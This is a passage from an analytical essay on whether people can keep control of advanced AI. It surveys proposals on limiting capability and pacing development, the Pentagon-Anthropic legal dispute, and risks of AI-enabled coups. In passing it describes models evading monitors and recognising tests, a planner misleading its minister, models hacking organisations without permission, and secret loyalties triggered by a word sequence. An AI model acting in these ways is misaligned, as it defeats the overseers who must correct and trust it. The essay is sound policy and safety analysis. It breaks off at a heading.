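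By the end of 2026, Gwern looked right about what companies would build. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

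The people in these figures chose to give software access to their accounts, so a government that wanted AI systems to remain advisers would have to forbid something that many of its voters like. The figures don't show that agents have replaced tools, however. Ten million is a small share of the people who use chatbots, and someone who sets up an agent may hardly use it, or may connect a calendar but not a bank account. A ministry also faces laws and audits that a shopper does not.

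Some evidence also supports Gwern's second reason. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training. On a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trained o3 to work through problems step by step before answering. Letting a model choose its own reasoning steps is very different from letting it buy gas, so a developer could accept Gwern's second reason and still keep the model from acting on the world.

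### Small services and missing properties

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed restricting scope instead. He described a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might forecast gas demand, another might draft contracts, and a third might schedule repairs. None would have an aim that outlasted its task. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent system could, including developing new services. Suleyman's separate systems for medicine and energy rely on a similar restriction.

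The ministry would lose the benefit of one system with access to all the information. One service may draft a contract that depends on a pipeline another service has closed, so somebody has to coordinate their work. If officials do it, they will be slow and will miss some of the interactions. If the ministry buys a coordinating service and makes it responsible for the whole winter, it will have largely recreated the single planner out of separate services. It would still be somewhat better off than with a single large model, because officials could give the coordinator a budget and an expiry date and, if they had time, read the messages between services.

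In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that a system becomes dangerous when it has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. A self-driving car can have autonomy and skill without generality, and a chatbot can have broad knowledge without much autonomy. To keep developers from combining all three, Aguirre would cap the computing power used to train and run a system, partly through security features built into AI chips. The cap on running a system would also limit its speed. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless, while those who left any one out would get some protection from this liability.

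In the heating example, removing any of the three properties would make the planner less useful. Without autonomy, it is an adviser like Karnofsky's tool. Without generality, it can't weigh gas contracts against hospital budgets. Without superior intelligence, it can't do what it was bought to do, which is to write a better plan than the ministry's staff. Some of these properties are also easier to restore than others. Raising a model's intelligence takes expensive training, but anyone can make a general chatbot more autonomous by writing a short program that feeds its answers back to it and connects it to a bank account. Liability may therefore have to fall on customers as well as developers.

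### A system that only explains

The most thorough attempt to remove agency is the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Its designers would train it to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people. If a supplier wrote that a contract was safe, the system would take as given only that the supplier had written this, and would look for the best explanation of why. This is meant to avoid the human simulator's fault of reporting what people believe.

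The system would also use several theories at once. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 95%, implies that a gas contract has a 0.1% chance of causing blackouts, and another, with a probability of 5%, implies a 40% chance. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the chance at 0.1%, about one-twentieth of that.

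A Scientist AI would have no goals and wouldn't carry out long tasks, so people or other systems would still have to do them. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for an AI agent. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm, and block any action above some threshold. Because it would have no goals of its own, it would have no reason to collude with the agent. People would still have to define harm and choose the threshold.

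They could also turn the Scientist AI itself into an agent quite easily. An official could write a program that lists thousands of plans, asks for the probability that each will keep homes warm, carries out the plan with the highest probability and repeats the process the next day. The program would pursue a goal even though the system only estimates probabilities. The program would also tend to select plans whose chances of success the system had overestimated. The design may remove the danger that a system develops aims nobody gave it, which would be a large gain, but it can't guarantee that people will stop to think before acting on its answers.

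### OpenAI's proposed limits

A rule could limit a system's capability, regardless of how people use its answers. OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, 2026. It proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards.

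OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence because, even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, had earlier criticised the company for imagining that AI could remain a "mere tool" indefinitely. In the 2026 proposal, OpenAI abandons the fourth premise of the tool assumption, that greater capability changes nothing, and would limit capability so that people can still judge, correct and stop the system.

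Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether researchers can still monitor the systems. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It wants shared limits partly so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

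The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Faisal adds that it has no timetable and no role for governments. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but if somebody else judges them and can refuse to approve them, a limit that loosens over time can still stop a company this year.

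Limiting how much smarter than people a system can be also assumes that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified this assumption, and cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence could be defined only as what intelligence tests measure. A regulator could avoid the problem by limiting particular abilities, such as how often a system gets past its monitors. OpenAI mentions other evaluations, but its main measure is a single number.

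### What perplexity measures

That number is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or part of a word). For a text of N tokens in which the model gave the actual tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity, or loss, is

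L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e^L, and e^(−L) is the model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean). Lower losses are better. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which they had not seen in training, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
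|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The case for perplexity is that predicting text well requires learning about whatever produced the text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI methods use abilities that come from training a good predictor. Perplexity also keeps changing after models reach the top score on ordinary tests.

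But the table also shows how hard it would be to choose a limit. A 2022 chatbot and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics are ten percentage points apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who set the limit at 0.70 would be guessing what a model at 0.71 could do.

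AI systems could also reach thresholds quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, overseers would have more than three years to develop the next set of safeguards as the loss fell from 0.76 to 0.69, but at the later rate they would have a little over five months.

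In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with three objections. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the details. The first is that perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, doesn't capture the model's gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 compared with 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The second is that a developer could change its training to worsen the loss without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

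Comparing companies would also be difficult. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even models with the same loss may gain different amounts from writing out longer reasoning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR think this might explain why OpenAI's losses broke their earlier trend in 2026 while broader measures of capability did not.

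Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far a system exceeds people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when overseers could still easily recognise most of its mistakes.

The gap that matters most for control is in predicting overseers, and it could widen with hardly any change in perplexity. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on what an overseer knows or believes, and a new model typically gives those tokens a probability of 90%, up from 20% for the old one. Its average loss is then lower by 0.001 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2), or 0.0015, which is about 2% of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such tokens may be even rarer in a test made of code. Much of what a model learns about its graders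 also comes from reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. A limit on how well a model predicts text therefore doesn't reliably limit how well it predicts people, though better predictors of text will probably predict people better too.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to what overseers should worry about, but developers would have to measure it with tests, and a model with that ability may recognise them.

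### Waiting between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes limiting how fast AI advances. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to prevent AI models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. One of his proposals is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each such model. It is also delaying the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks.

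A waiting period slows the growth of the gap between a system's abilities and people's, but it doesn't limit how large the gap can get. It also gives people time to study each model before its work shapes the next one. How much this helps depends on how many people study the model. Checking 300 of the planner's decisions would take one official about 30 working weeks, so a 14-day wait would require 15 officials and a 60-day wait would require four.

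The period would also delay AI progress less than one might expect. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modelled both versions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The delay to automated research is about as long as a single wait, so the delays from successive waits would hardly accumulate. One likely reason is that developers can keep making progress with their previous model.

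Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the estimate is slightly low.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He supposes that Anthropic can no longer stop its own system after six more generations of Claude, and that nothing progresses during the waits. The 14-day commitment then gains 84 days (6 × 14). He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down slightly when he needs to stop. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its rivals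 do, since a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

His arithmetic favours Amodei because it counts every day of waiting as a day gained, and 84 days is still very little. But it measures only the delay. The second wait would be worth far more than 14 days if people found a dangerous flaw during it and stopped the project, and almost nothing if they had no power to stop it or spent the time preparing a release. Amodei's proposal includes outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training, which makes his waiting period more useful than OpenAI's thresholds would be without anyone to enforce them.

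### Capable systems with little power

All these limits assume that a large capability gap endangers control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic measures. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. A planner with a spending limit of £5 million a day can't spend £50 million in one day, however clever it is, unless it can change the limit or get someone else to spend the money.

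On this view, overseers should worry more about what a system can access than about how capable it is. Other industries already control powerful systems without understanding every step, through methods such as audits, circuit breakers and giving each program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their work time on this kind of control. They also expect AI to spread slowly through risky industries, because companies have to change how they work and regulators demand evidence of safety.

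They also doubt that the gap can grow very large at some important tasks. Some outcomes depend so much on chance that more intelligence hardly helps to predict them. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Predicting overseers may have a similar limit. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so no model could predict every answer. But a planner may only need to know which pages the minister doesn't read in order to mislead her.

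Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They want institutions to reform, and call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence.

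This is the strongest available argument that the minister could keep control of a planner far more capable than her ministry. It is also practical, because she could impose a spending limit tomorrow, before anyone solves alignment. Its weakness is that many organisations have reasons to give a system power rather than withhold it. The software company that told its developers to double their output kept its review process, but people then reviewed a smaller share of the changes. Muse's users gave it access within weeks. A ministry that has to approve each purchase will pay more for gas when prices move by the minute, and after two good winters somebody will propose raising the limit.

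Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that officials would then be choosing to give up control, and that good rules could stop them. Banks and airlines already operate under rules that cost them money. Those rules have lasted partly because regulators could understand the accidents that happened when the rules were relaxed. An AI planner's mistakes may be harder to trace, and an official who raises its limit may be relying on the planner's forecast of what will happen if she doesn't.

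## Whether a state or a single person could hold the controls

A ministry that caps its planner's spending also has to consider what other countries allow theirs to do. In this rivalry, the tool assumption becomes the belief that whichever state builds the strongest AI system first will command the power that comes with it. Even if such a system brings power, it doesn't follow that the state will wield it.

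### The national form

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with covert cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They also want states to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors and to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

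The deterrence part of this strategy works whether or not a project's owners can control their system. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, because the owners could use a system they control to dominate everyone else, and a system they don't control could harm everyone. The advice about armed forces does depend on control, since an army that relies on AI is stronger only if its commanders can still direct it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi points out that people who nominally have control but can't exercise it have lost it.

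American leaders made a much stronger assumption in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic. President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose.

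Both men treated permission as enough for control, so that once the company drops its conditions, the commander-in-chief decides what the model does. Permission is enough with a rifle, because the soldier knows what it will do when he fires it, but a general who is allowed to give a model any lawful order still has to find out whether it will do what he meant.

### The personal form

Mark Zuckerberg applies the same belief to individuals. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter, he writes that superintelligence could become "a tool for personal empowerment" or a force that replaces large parts of society. He promises to put this power in people's hands to direct towards what they value, according to PPC Land's *Meta CEO unveils personal superintelligence vision for everyone*. The idea is attractive because if millions of people each commanded a capable system, no single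 ruler would command them all.

But the company trains the system, runs it on its own computers and can replace it overnight. Suppose a man asks his assistant for the cheapest loan, and the company has trained it to favour lenders that advertise. He would notice only if he repeated the search himself, which is the work he wanted the assistant to do.

He would be closer to control if Meta published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because he could then run a copy that nobody else could change. However, Zuckerberg's letter says Meta will have to be careful about what it releases this way (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). That caution is reasonable, since people can remove the safeguards from a published model, but it also leaves Meta with the final say over what everyone's personal system will do.

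Even a perfectly obedient assistant would give its user less power than it seems to. If a tenant and her landlord both have brilliant advisers, neither gains much over the other, but the company that runs both advisers can see what each side is planning.

### From the ruler to the model

A head of government is further from the model than the man who wants a loan. Suppose the prime minister orders that hospitals must keep their heating this winter whatever it costs. The order changes form each time someone passes it on:

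| Link | Form of the order | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister to ministry | A written instruction | Parliament, auditors and journalists, if they can get a copy |
| Ministry to company | A contract term | Lawyers can read the term, and officials can test the planner |
| Company to engineers | Training examples and scores | Other engineers, if they have time |
| Engineers to planner | Changes to billions of numbers | Nobody directly, so people rely on tests |

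The prime minister can read the instruction and the contract, but he depends on other people's reports for everything else. His officials can test whether the planner protects hospitals in a simulated winter, though it may recognise the simulation. The company's executives can ask for a review of the training code, but AI now writes most of that code. The engineers can look up every number in the model and still not know what it will do in January.

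The people at each link make it hard for a ruler to verify that his legitimate orders are carried out, but they also protect everyone else because they can refuse illegitimate ones. If the prime minister ordered the ministry to cut off the heating in districts that had voted against him, a civil servant might leak the order, or an engineer might decline to train the planner to follow it.

### A developer as a security risk

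The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about who controls the middle of this chain. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing laws were written without AI surveillance in mind.

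On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

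Agencies began to carry out Trump's order the same day, and by the end of the following week the Treasury's staff could no longer use Claude. Anyone could confirm that by trying to log in, but it is much harder to check that a model will do whatever its commanders intend. The Pentagon's case rested partly on that difficulty. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

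The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model it had already delivered. Anthropic could not alter the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. The model would not change by itself, and an update meant training a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use, and Anthropic did not supervise the tests.

Anthropic could not check on the Pentagon either. Its restrictions existed only in a contract, and it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. It therefore had to trust the department about that use, just as the department had to trust Anthropic about anything its tests had missed.

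On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the claim that the government could not trust the company itself. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had misused the first law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system.

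Four weeks later, on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

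Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

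The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on hidden switches. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work during it. But the Pentagon could have met that need by choosing another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do.

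However, switching suppliers would not have removed the influence that the appeals court described. If the Pentagon keeps a version that it has tested thoroughly, it knows more about how that version behaves, but its rivals move ahead. If it accepts new versions, their developers have already shaped how those versions will respond to orders that nobody has yet given. This applies to Anthropic and equally to a company with a more accommodating contract. If the Pentagon trained its own model, its own engineers would have the same influence. Nor would a new contract make the technology easier to understand. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

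### The companies check themselves

Four days after losing to the US government in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI.

The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) also describes it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that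 the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Under this arrangement, the companies run the monitoring, hire the auditors and answer to their own boards. The government can confirm that an auditor exists and has delivered a report, but it would need its own experts and access to learn whether the auditor missed something. A voluntary accord also gives the government no legal power to stop a model that fails.

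Companies also hire the accountants who audit their books, and that works tolerably well. But American law requires those books to follow common rules, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditors have no comparable rules to work from. They may still find serious problems, as METR did when it tested OpenAI's monitoring system, and the accord allows for federal legislation that could give their findings some force.

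The government told two courts that it couldn't trust Anthropic as a supplier, yet it currently relies on Anthropic and five other companies for much of the evidence that their models are safe.

### Power that moves to the system

Some critics think that even a state with excellent auditors would eventually lose control. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would take over their owners' power instead of adding to it. On this view, even if a state won the AI race, its officials would lose their authority to the system, and each step along the way might look sensible to the people who took it.

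Suppose two armies both require an officer to approve every move, and each approval takes ten minutes. One army then lets its AI system decide alone in ten seconds. It can now make 360 moves an hour while its rival makes six, so the rival removes its officers from the decision too. Neither army has gained an advantage, and both have lost their officers' judgement. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes generals who must constantly defer to AI, or put it in charge, to avoid giving the enemy a decisive advantage.

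This argument works even if the system wants nothing, but it doesn't show that the generals have lost all control. They might still choose the aims of the war, decide when to end it and replace a system whose results they dislike. They would have less power to do these things if they also relied on the system to tell them what the results were, what peace terms the enemy would accept and which replacement to buy.

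Rulers have sometimes lost power in roughly this way to subordinates they could not do without. The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. Their mayor of the palace originally managed the royal household. Over generations the mayors took over appointments, land grants and command of the army, while royal documents still went out in the king's name. When King Theuderic IV died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty and governed until his own death four years later.

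Charles's son Pepin finished the process. According to the Frankish royal annals, he asked the Pope whether it was right for the Franks to have kings without power, and the Pope replied that the man who had the power should have the title. In 751 Pepin became king and sent the last Merovingian, Childeric III, to a monastery. Einhard, who wrote a biography of Pepin's son Charlemagne, described the late Merovingians receiving ambassadors and giving them answers that others had taught them. Einhard served the family that had replaced those kings, so he had a motive to make them look useless, and modern historians think he exaggerated.

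The analogy has serious limits. The mayors had estates and soldiers and wanted to advance their families, while an AI system may have no similar ambition. The kings were weak partly because several of them inherited the throne as children, not because the mayors were vastly more intelligent. The process was also slow enough for people to resist it. In the seventh century the mayor Grimoald put his son on the throne, and his rivals had Grimoald killed. One case also can't establish how often subordinates displace their rulers. Otto von Bismarck seemed indispensable to Germany, but Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890.

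The story is better evidence that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. The mayors kept kings on the throne for decades because the Frankish nobles accepted a Merovingian's authority more readily than one another's. A state could similarly keep its ministers, and keep requiring their signatures, long after it had stopped relying on their judgement.

Pepin took a kingdom for himself by using an office that others depended on. In that respect he resembles the head of an AI company at least as much as an AI system.

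### Power that a few people keep

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that if control works, a small group or even one person could use AI systems to seize power, perhaps in an established democracy. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

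*AI-enabled coups* bases its argument on the fact that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. They need soldiers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If a coup requires 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, all 20 will cooperate only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is 59%.

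The systems might refuse too, but 15 copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, because they had the same training.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI could make coups easier. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect. Or a few officials could get exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to gain power until they were ready for a coup.

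The people who train the planner could make it secretly loyal to someone other than the prime minister. Suppose an engineer trains it to serve the prime minister until it reads a particular sequence of six words, and to obey the company's chief executive from then on. If the words come from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possible sequences. An auditor who tried a million of them every second would need about 32 billion years to try them all. Auditors would do better to look for evidence of the training, such as unexplained data or changes to the code, but they would need access to the company's records to find it.

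Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several institutions. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers would make it harder for one chief executive to control everything, but models from different companies can share the same flaws.

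Some of these remedies conflict with what the Pentagon demanded. A model that won't help a president stage a coup has to refuse some presidential orders, including some that the president says are lawful. Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance or weapons that fire without a soldier's decision, and these are among the uses that would help a coup most. But a company that decides which orders its models refuse has power that no voter gave it. Legislators could reduce both dangers by setting the rules for refusal in public and letting courts and experts from rival companies check whether the models follow them.

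### Which failure might come first

Whether either fear is justified depends on two separate conditions, the system's obedience and the number of people who can check or refuse its orders:

| | Several institutions can check and refuse orders | A few people give the orders alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The system reliably obeys** | The state commands a powerful tool | The few can seize or keep power |
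| **The system does not reliably obey** | Nobody commands it, but many people are in a position to notice and object | Nobody commands it, and few people are left who could notice or object |

Aguirre fears every outcome in the bottom row, while Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with the top right. The national form of the tool assumption holds only in the top left, which requires both a system that obeys the ruler and institutions that can refuse him.

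A state might well have AI that can replace its soldiers and clerks before it has AI that no team of experts can restrain. Control becomes harder as the gap in capability between AI systems and their overseers grows, and the first kind of system may be much less capable than the second. If AI advances gradually, there could be a period when systems are capable enough to carry out a coup and still obedient enough for someone to order one.

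It isn't certain which danger would come first. Models have already attacked real organisations without their developers' permission, so they may disobey in some areas, such as hacking, before they can run an army. If AI advances very quickly, there could also be little time between the two dangers.

Plotters who used AI to seize power might then lose control to it. A comment on LessWrong's post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A ruler who replaced his officers with AI would also lose the people most likely to warn him that it had stopped obeying.

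### How each fear changes the reasons to race

Two states are deciding whether to race for superintelligence. Each gains 10 if it wins and controls the system, and loses 10 if its rival does. Both lose 100 if nobody controls the system, and neither gains or loses anything if both hold back. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the fear of a rival winning and the fear of losing control each affect the decision.

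If c is the chance that the winner controls its system, a state that races alone can expect

10c − 100(1 − c)

This is positive only if c is above 10/11, or about 91%. Under the national form of the tool assumption, c is 100%, so racing looks obviously right. If Aguirre is right, c is near zero, and winning is a disaster for the winner too.

A state whose rival is already racing has a harder choice. Suppose the rival has a chance c₁ of keeping control if it races alone, and the winner's chance falls to c₂ if both states race and cut corners. If the second state holds back, its expected payoff is −10c₁ − 100(1 − c₁). If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the possible gain from its own controlled victory cancels the possible loss from its rival's, so its expected payoff is −100(1 − c₂). Joining is better only if c₂ is more than nine tenths of c₁. If c₁ is 80%, for example, the second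 state should stay out if joining would lower the chance of control below 72%, even though its rival will then win.

Fear of a coup makes winning the race worth less to citizens. Suppose they value a victory by their own country at 10, and a foreign victory or a coup at home at −10. If they believe there is a 30% chance that a few people at home will use the system to seize power after their country wins, winning is worth only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to them. It is still worth at least 10 to the people who would seize power, and they may be the ones who decide whether to race.

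Sabotage could discourage racing whichever fear is justified. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds them up, but doubts it could halt progress permanently. The paper also warns that deterrence could escalate into war. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

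Deterrence is also a poor defence against a coup. A foreign government may be able to find and destroy a data centre, but it would find it very hard to learn whose orders the system inside would follow.

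## Whether a faithful substitute would leave people in control

Suppose people have found that the minister's planner would follow the elected government's orders, as it should. It correctly predicts what she would decide on every question if she knew the facts and had time to think, and it acts accordingly. Such predictions may fail for many reasons, but this example assumes they don't. Homes stay warm, hospitals keep their budgets, and the minister no longer signs anything. The planner serves her well, but that alone doesn't put her in control.

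### What the minister would still hold

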